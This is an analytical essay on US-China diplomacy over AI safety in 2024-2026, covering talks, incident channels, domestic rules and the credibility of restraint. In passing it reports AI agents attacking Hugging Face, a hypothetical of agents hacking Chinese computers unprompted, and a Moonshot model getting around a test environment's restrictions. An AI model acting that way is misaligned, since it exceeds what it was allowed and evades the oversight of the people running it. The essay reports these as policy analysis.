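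Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which makes it a very small contribution to safety. It could still be a costly signal, because that depends on what the sender gives up. A six-week delay could matter a great deal to a company competing with OpenAI for customers and investors.

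The delay is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic means what it says. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell how soon training would otherwise have begun, since companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the call to slow down is sincere. The official also thinks that a sincere company would have a 50 percent chance of announcing such a delay, and a company seeking advantage would have a 30 percent chance. The announcement should then raise the official's estimate that the call is sincere to about 42 percent, which is a real change but far too small to justify accepting limits on Chinese AI in return.

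Beijing's main suspicion is also about the United States rather than Anthropic. The delay set Anthropic back against OpenAI and Google, which could carry on, so it reduced the American lead little or not at all. Two or three days is about 1 to 3 percent of a lead of three to nine months. A delay shared by all the leading American companies, with no new restrictions on China, would have been much more informative to Beijing.

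The pause in releases is harder to interpret. It costs Anthropic revenue, but the company can still use an unreleased model internally, and Chinese developers can't learn from that model's outputs. The pause protects the public from misuse but could also slow Chinese competitors, and a suspicious official in Beijing would probably notice the effect on competitors first.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is closer to a common ceiling than to a freeze, so Chinese companies could catch up with the leaders at each stage. In principle, China should prefer it to Amodei's plan. However, OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing this, and its effect would depend on who set the limits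 and judged the safeguards.

OpenAI suggested measuring models' ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also create a problem between the two countries, because anyone can run the test on an open-weight Chinese model, but outsiders would need the company's help to run it properly on a closed American one. An agreement based on perplexity would open China's best-known models to inspection from the first day, while Beijing would have to take the American scores largely on trust unless its own testers, or others it accepted, could check them.

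## The official talks of 2024 and 2026

Only governments can let a rival's testers check the test scores that companies publish, or agree on whom to call when an AI system goes badly wrong. American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. Six months later their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

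### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the Geneva talks at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they would not negotiate over their technology protection policies, which include the chip controls, or work jointly on frontier research. They wanted to compare views of AI's dangers and explain how Washington was handling them.

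Each government's summary of the meeting included its main grievance. The White House said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

The Geneva talks could not have resolved either grievance. The Americans had already ruled out concessions on chips, and the Chinese would not accept that their government was the danger. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington wanted to discuss China's uses of AI while continuing to slow China down, and an American official could conclude that Beijing cared about safety mainly as a way to get chips. Both conclusions go further than the evidence, because governments often repeat a standing complaint whatever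 the meeting is about.

The choice of delegates added to the distrust. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Americans complained that Beijing had sent diplomats who manage relations with the United States and too few people who understood the technology. The complaint has some force. A diplomat can deliver a position but probably can't explain, as some of China's scientists could have, which test result would persuade Chinese engineers to hold back a model.

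But Washington had given China little reason to send them, since it had ruled out joint research. The Americans' own leaders, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, worked on technology as a matter of national security and foreign policy. Beijing could take that choice as a sign that Washington saw the talks as part of the competition.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

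In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI.

Both leaders promised something they already intended to do. The United States had said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders keep the country's nuclear forces under tight central control, and in a 2022 position paper they had called for AI to remain under human control. Neither side had to act first, admit inspectors or give up income. Each would also benefit if the other kept the promise, because an automatic launch after a false alarm could kill millions in both countries.

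The suspicion that a proposal is meant to freeze one side's lead hardly applies to the statement. The United States had several times as many warheads as China, but the statement doesn't stop China from building more. It doesn't limit the capability of AI models either.

A better argument that the statement could slow a competitor rests on the size of each country's arsenal. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to fear a surprise attack that kills its leaders and destroys most of its weapons, so it might be more tempted to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to make sure it could strike back. A promise to keep humans in control might therefore restrict China more than the United States. In practice it probably restricts China only slightly, since a Communist Party that insists on controlling the army is unlikely to want a machine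 to decide on nuclear war.

In the statement, China accepted a standard that Western governments had promoted. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and Washington had urged Beijing to follow. But the statement gives nobody the power to interpret it or certify that a country complies, so China did not put itself under an American-run system.

The statement was easy to accept because its wording leaves a good deal open, which also makes it weak evidence of either side's motives. Both countries can still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to judge a warning produced by software would formally control the decision, but might have little basis for rejecting the software's advice.

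### From Beijing to New York in 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern in both capitals about AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed after the summit to a new round of official talks on AI safety but announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed the idea without formalizing it. Both accounts could be accurate if Trump and Xi agreed in principle and left the arrangements to their officials.

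Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

Some Chinese commentary was openly suspicious. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could be used to contain China. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington had sought the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. They pointed in particular to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in Shanghai that month, a reference to the founding of WAICO.

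The Shanghai agreement cannot explain why Washington wanted talks, because Trump and Xi had taken up the idea two months earlier. Mythos fits the dates better, though a broader fear of losing the lead, which Geopolitechs found in American thinking that spring, could also have played a part.

Yuyuan Tantian's warning is harder to test because it concerns how Washington might use the talks later. If the warning is right, American negotiators will eventually ask for limits that fall mainly on Chinese companies, such as a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models, without offering comparable restraint. Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 included such a demand. The account's link to the state makes its warning worth noticing, but Beijing continued the talks. Beijing may have used the warning to prepare the Chinese public for a refusal if American demands grew, or to tell Washington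 which demands it would refuse.

The sharpest dispute before the talks was over distillation. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had argued in talks in July that distillation was a standard technique.

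Both positions have some merit. Distillation is common and can be legal, but a company can reasonably complain when another breaks its terms of use to copy its model on a large scale. The accusation affected how each side could read the other's safety proposals, though it was not a safety proposal itself. Chinese officials had just watched Washington prepare a case for further restrictions, and American officials had reason to think that anything they disclosed in a technical exchange might end up in a Chinese model.

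Neither government cancelled the talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two governments had established the dialogue and might meet again in two months. He also said that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

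China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two sides' first dialogue on AI, held under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" evidently means the first under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks took place two years earlier.

In the new setting, more powerful officials handle AI. Bessent and He negotiate over tariffs and can help arrange a bargain, which the delegates in Geneva could not. But this also makes it easier to treat safety as one more item to trade. An American who sees an alert system discussed alongside farm exports may suspect that China will demand concessions in return for its cooperation, and a Chinese official may suspect the same of Washington.

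### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. This was a much milder objection to American restrictions than the one in Geneva. According to the same account, Trump replied that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

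Each government then published its own text. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House version, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
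| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two versions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other, are otherwise almost identical. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's text keeps the ordinary term. The difference could still cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Someone who took the American name literally might think that the dialogue excluded today's chatbots and cyberattacks.

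Neither text contains a limit on AI, a duty to test models or any change to the chip controls, so there is little basis yet for any of the three suspicions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the talks to stay this limited, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A two-country forum suits that position better than the United Nations, which China usually prefers, but it also gives Beijing recognition as Washington's equal in AI.

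The larger gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The choice of definition could revive the suspicions. If Washington counted copying models as an incident, Beijing would receive accusations through a line meant for emergencies. If Beijing counted politically sensitive content, as the broad word *anquan* would allow, Americans would receive requests for censorship.

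Even with a good definition, a government has to want to report. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into computers in China without being told to. Reporting this would embarrass Washington, causing 2 units of harm. If Washington stays silent, there is a 50 percent chance that China traces the attack to the United States. If China does trace it, there is a 20 percent chance that it mistakes the attack for a deliberate one and retaliates, causing 40 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 4 units, so Washington should report.

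If the agents left so few traces that China had only a 10 percent chance of finding the source, the expected loss from silence would be 0.8, and Washington would be tempted to say nothing. It would have even less reason to report an accident contained inside a laboratory. The channel is therefore most likely to carry news of incidents that the other side would have discovered anyway. That is useful for preventing an accidental war, but it would leave out many of the near misses that safety researchers could learn from.

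The example is plausible. If the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had hit a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether the American government was behind it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system would not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on vulnerabilities they share. He recommended named points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agreed that such a system was feasible, but doubted whether governments would use it effectively. He also noted that it did not include the private sector. That is a serious omission, since the company running a model will usually know about an accident before its government does.

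Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials on an AI channel would need standing permission to answer, because a government that waits for its leaders to agree on a position may stay silent in the hours when an explanation matters most.

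### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, so the referral is consistent with the commerce ministry's account that the dialogue had moved to economic officials. Mao may also have deflected the question because no date had been set.

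In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither September text had mentioned testing. Exchanging methods would be a sensible next step because neither side would have to hand over a model. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as pending and found no public statement about who would staff the alert channel.

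Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. They discussed AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention a round of the AI Dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the incident channel. Five days later, a photo caption in a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) still gave November as the date for the next dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

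The clearest known result is modest. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They had little time to do so. The meeting lasted an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and also covered trade, farm exports and Iran.

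Trump's remark was still a change of tone. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. The two leaders have not defined the minimum, which could be anything from a telephone number to a ban on certain models. Abiri suggests the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. An answer would show much more about both governments' intentions, because it would put duties on their own companies.

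A Chinese regulator's remarks in 2023 suggested that China demanded chips in return for talking about safety, but a more recent report says Beijing may no longer tie AI talks to chip supplies. The Shenzhen summit was also a small test of whether China still made that demand. On 16 November, three days before the summit, Washington announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Xi nevertheless called for coordination on AI safety, and in Xinhua's account he did not complain about chips.

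That is consistent with the report, and it weakens the American suspicion that China raises safety only to win relief from the controls. But Beijing had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, because the two countries were negotiating tariff cuts and their trade truce was due to expire in January. A better test would be whether China keeps attending technical sessions after a new restriction when no trade deal is at stake.

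### Talks as a source of intelligence

Each government suspects the other of using talks to collect information. American officials allege that spies attend track-two meetings on AI. Outsiders can seldom verify this about a particular participant, but it is plausible in general. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, has openly taken part in dialogues with American research organizations for years.

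Former American officials have defended official talks partly because these talks, too, produce intelligence. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. In July 2026, she told a public event in San Francisco that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, Chow reports. She warned that ending contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

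Chu's remark gives Chinese officials a strong argument against joint testing. It is not evidence of a plan behind the 2026 talks, because Chu left her post in Beijing long ago and was trying to persuade Americans that dialogue served their interests. But it does make the fears of the Chinese experts described by Geopolitechs more reasonable. If Americans object to Chinese participants who report to an intelligence service, they should expect Beijing to object when an American describes talks as a way to find weak points.

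Learning about the other side is also a legitimate purpose of talks. Washington will keep misreading a Chinese safety measure unless someone explains it, and Beijing cannot judge an American warning without knowing how American laboratories test their models. The danger depends on what participants disclose. A list of emergency contacts reveals almost nothing, a description of a test reveals a little, and test results for an unreleased model could show a rival how capable the model is and how to attack it.

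Delegates to official talks know that their counterparts will report what they hear, and they can clear their answers beforehand. A company researcher at an unofficial (track-two) meeting may speak more freely to someone introduced as a fellow scholar. The risk of spying is therefore a stronger reason for caution in unofficial meetings than for refusing official ones.

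## Two tests of sincerity: conduct at home and timing

A government can learn something about a rival's motives by checking whether the rival has put its own companies under the rules it recommends to others. It can also check whether the rival makes and drops proposals as the balance of power shifts, as one would expect if it used them for advantage.

Rules at home are better evidence of sincerity than speeches because companies have to bear the cost of complying. But a government may regulate AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and a government that sincerely wants both countries to slow down may refuse to do so alone for fear that the other will overtake it. Measures that hardly slow anyone, such as publishing test results and reporting accidents, are therefore the fairest test.

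### China's rules and its laboratories

China has regulated AI earlier and more heavily than the United States, but mostly to control information. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. Platforms had to promote "positive energy" and socialist values, label synthetic media and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. These rules are strong evidence that Beijing can bind its companies when it wants to, but they provide very little evidence about whether it fears an AI catastrophe.

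Concern about losing control of AI appears in a separate series of guidance documents, which carry no penalties. A national standards committee, TC260, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Its drafters thought future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control.

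TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The framework says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and it urges vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This is close to the danger that alarmed Amodei, and the committee can't have written a long technical document over a weekend to answer him. That same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson complained about "fearmongering". Beijing evidently objected more to Amodei's terms than to his description of the danger.

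The framework also has weaknesses as evidence. Its drafters put promoting AI innovation first. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as carrying out China's 2023 Initiative, which proposed testing by levels of risk but left the levels undefined. An appendix now gives principles for grading risks, but the framework itself sets no penalty for companies that disregard them. Chinese regulators issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026, which call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and leave final decisions to users. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, which is much weaker than requiring them.

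Until recently, Chinese developers published little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Companies can test without publishing, so the figure is a better measure of openness than of caution. The safety work that Chinese institutions did publish often dealt with everyday faults. In the first half of a 2025 safety report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, the only results from its own safety benchmark concerned hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

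The record improved in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent released its Hy4 model with an 81-page document that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek asked an outside assessor to check whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do in cybersecurity, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its newest model closed.

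Moonshot's decision is the most informative of these because it made the product less capable. In August, an earlier Moonshot model had got around the restrictions of a British test environment, so the company had a concrete reason to worry. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret because a company can charge more for a model that nobody can download.

Some of China's leading scientists have warned about advanced AI for years, mostly in Chinese and to Chinese audiences. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them, including Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015 and signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He has since called for building better defences instead of slowing AI down. These warnings count against the American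 suspicion that Chinese experts talk about safety only to slow the United States. They are weaker evidence of what institutions will fund. Huang has called for investing as much in countering risks as in development, but Logogram finds that his own academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

### The security minister's essay

On 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in a magazine run by the cyberspace regulator. He named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

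China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives a fuller account. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. He called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned of automated cyberattacks, foreign spying, and Chinese users entering sensitive data into foreign AI products. Most of these dangers come from people using AI against China, and none involves AI escaping human control.

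Puel (2026) concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that the Communist Party worries mainly about AI's effect on its hold over politics. Chen's essay supports that conclusion, but his ministry exists to catch spies and protect the regime, so he would probably have put political security first whatever his colleagues thought about runaway AI. The standards committee, which has a different job, published its warning about self-improving AI the day after Chen's essay appeared.

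Thorbecke argues that a party obsessed with control also has reason to fear runaway AI, because autonomous machines could threaten its grip on power. This is plausible, but it gives Beijing a reason to control how people use AI in China, not necessarily to limit how capable AI becomes. Chen asked for both specific laws on AI research and use and more work on the chips and software that would make Chinese AI stronger.

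The timing of Chen's essay was probably routine, though it looks suspicious because he published it a day after Amodei's. China holds its national cybersecurity week in September, which gives him an occasion to write. Jiang (2025) reports in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* that in September 2025 Chen wrote for a magazine of the same regulator, accusing some countries of monopolizing rules to hold China back. In *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*, Liu Zhen describes another of his essays for the regulator's journal, which ranked internet rumours as the most prevalent hazard. His priorities and his complaint about foreign rules are therefore older than the American call to slow down.

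### American rules and the gap in federal law

Some Chinese experts argue that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would strengthen its own rules before racing ahead, according to Geopolitechs. This criticism fits the federal government, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

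Several states have since acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes an Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will begin in 2028.

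These state laws address catastrophic risk more directly than China's binding rules do, and they apply to the companies that build the most capable models. They show that many American legislators take the danger seriously. But the states do not negotiate with Beijing, and their laws show much less about whether the White House takes the danger seriously.

Federal conduct falls furthest short on incident reporting. In September 2026, Washington proposed that the two governments notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, but Congress has passed no frontier AI law requiring American companies to report such incidents to Washington. A reporting requirement would barely slow a company down, so fear of being overtaken by China is a poor excuse for not having one.

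Congress may still pass AI safety legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Legislators risk little by introducing a bill, but passing one of these would be stronger evidence of sincerity because it would bind American companies whether or not China did the same.

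So far, Chinese officials have written more about loss of control in national guidance, while American states have imposed more legal duties to guard against it. Neither national government legally requires frontier safety tests. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. If that legislation required developers to test for loss of control, it would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's concern than another version of the framework.

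### Whether proposals follow the size of the lead

The Chinese theory about timing is that Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Some in the West claim that Beijing avoids talks in fields where it is behind. China gave some grounds for this claim in 2020, when it refused to join nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia and pointed to its much smaller arsenal.

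Seven occasions allow a rough check of both claims for AI. Most figures for the American lead come from Stanford University's AI Index, which compares the best model from each country. Abiri cites the Index's finding that the gap fell from nine percent in January 2024 to two percent in February 2025. The figure for October 2026 comes from the state-run China Daily.

| Date | Occasion | American lead, nearest measure | Washington | Beijing |
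|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 9 percent (January 2024) | Signed, weeks after tightening chip controls | Signed |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Between 9 and 2 percent | Took part | Took part |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | 2 percent (February 2025) | Refused to sign | Signed |
| July 2025 | Rival AI plans | 2 percent (February 2025); 2.7 percent (March 2026) | Set out to counter Chinese influence | Proposed WAICO |
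| May 2026 | Beijing summit | 2.7 percent (March 2026) | Agreed to talks | Agreed to talks |
| September 2026 | AI Dialogue | About 3 percent (October 2026) | Agreed to a regular dialogue | Agreed to a regular dialogue |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Probably wider (December 2026) | Spoke of guardrails, days after adding chip limits | Called for coordination |

The Chinese theory fits May and September 2026. It fails for February and July 2025, when the American lead was about as small as in 2026 and Washington wanted less talk of safety. The other three occasions are unclear because Washington combined talks with new chip restrictions around Bletchley and Shenzhen, and the lead was changing quickly at the time of Geneva.

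The United States first refused to sign a safety text and later sought a dialogue, though its measured lead over China was between two and three percent both times. The size of the lead therefore cannot explain the change, and the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 explains it better. Defenders of the Chinese theory could reply that officials act on the lead they perceive, and that Washington was slow to notice how far China had come. That is possible, though DeepSeek's R1 model had already alarmed Washington before the Paris summit.

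The Baruch Plan also counts against the theory, because the United States proposed international control while it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. The plan fits a different Chinese complaint that Geopolitechs reports, which is that once Washington has a strategic technology, it tries to keep others from obtaining it.

The simple form of the Western claim about Beijing is wrong, because China took part on all seven occasions even though it was behind on every one by the nearest measure. A narrower version, that Beijing avoids commitments where it lags, has more support. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement on thresholds for severe risks. But one refusal does not establish that China refused because it was behind. Stanford's index found that Chinese and American models have repeatedly traded the lead since 2025, according to Geopolitechs. Neither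 country has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI in that time, regardless of which had the best model.

China's domestic record is better evidence that its attitude depends on how strong it feels. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing tightened its control of technology when it was confident and loosened it when it felt behind. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how far ahead American companies were, regulators proposed that AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules were softer. China's economy was also in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technological gap from that of the need for growth.

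If the same pattern holds for limits on frontier AI, China would be more willing to accept them when it felt it was catching up. American chip controls would then make Beijing less willing to agree to the restraint Washington wants. This contradicts the usual American view that a larger lead gives Washington more bargaining power.

Seven cases are too few to establish any of these patterns. If each case had two possible outcomes, guessing by coin toss would get at least five of the seven right about 23 percent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since five fall in Donald Trump's second term and the last three belong to the same round of diplomacy.

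### Misperception or an accurate reading

Scholars disagree about whether the two governments are caught in a security dilemma that neither wants, or whether each is right that the other intends to dominate.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, lean towards the first view. They argue that believing superintelligence could let one state take over the world may set off an intense security dilemma, even though nobody knows whether the belief is true. Capabilities are also hard to measure, so the two sides can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want Washington to improve safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race.

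American statements give even an unbiased Chinese official good reason to conclude that influential Americans want to hold China back. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

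American officials can point to Chinese ambitions in the same way. In 2017, China set a goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030. Chen describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", in the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. He had made a similar point about military AI in April, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

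These statements show that both countries want to be ahead. They don't settle whether either would use a lead to threaten the other's survival, and are poor evidence that either country is feigning its fear of AI. Chinese standards writers and American state legislators had little to gain abroad by warning about catastrophic risks in documents meant for their own companies. So each government is probably wrong to infer from its rival's desire to lead that the rival's safety concerns are insincere.

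Countries may doubt a rival's promise of restraint even if they judge its current motives correctly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that remain even if the promise is sincere.

A breakthrough could give the United States a reason to break a promise not to exploit its lead in AI. Suppose that breaking the promise would lose it 10 units through damaged trust, while exploiting its lead would gain it 5. Even a selfish government would then keep its word, so Beijing could believe the promise. If a breakthrough raised the gain to 50 and the loss stayed at 10, a selfish government would break it. Beijing can foresee this today, so it can learn little from good behaviour now about what a much stronger United States would do. Patell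 and Guest add that the penalty for breaking the promise might also shrink, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

The other difficulty is that a country's intentions can change with its leaders. Suppose Beijing were certain that the current American president meant well, but saw a 20 percent chance at each election that a hostile government would take power. The chance that the next three governments would all be restrained would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Some Chinese observers already doubt that American commitments will outlast the president who makes them. China's leaders can also change their aims, even without competitive national elections, and China would face both difficulties if it took the lead.

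Patell and Guest see some hope for restraint. Beijing may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, or expect to catch up before the United States could use it. Washington would then only have to make Beijing somewhat less afraid, for long enough to avert a preventive attack. They suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern American models. Such a promise would be easy to make, but Beijing would need a way to check that the models in use still followed the same instructions.
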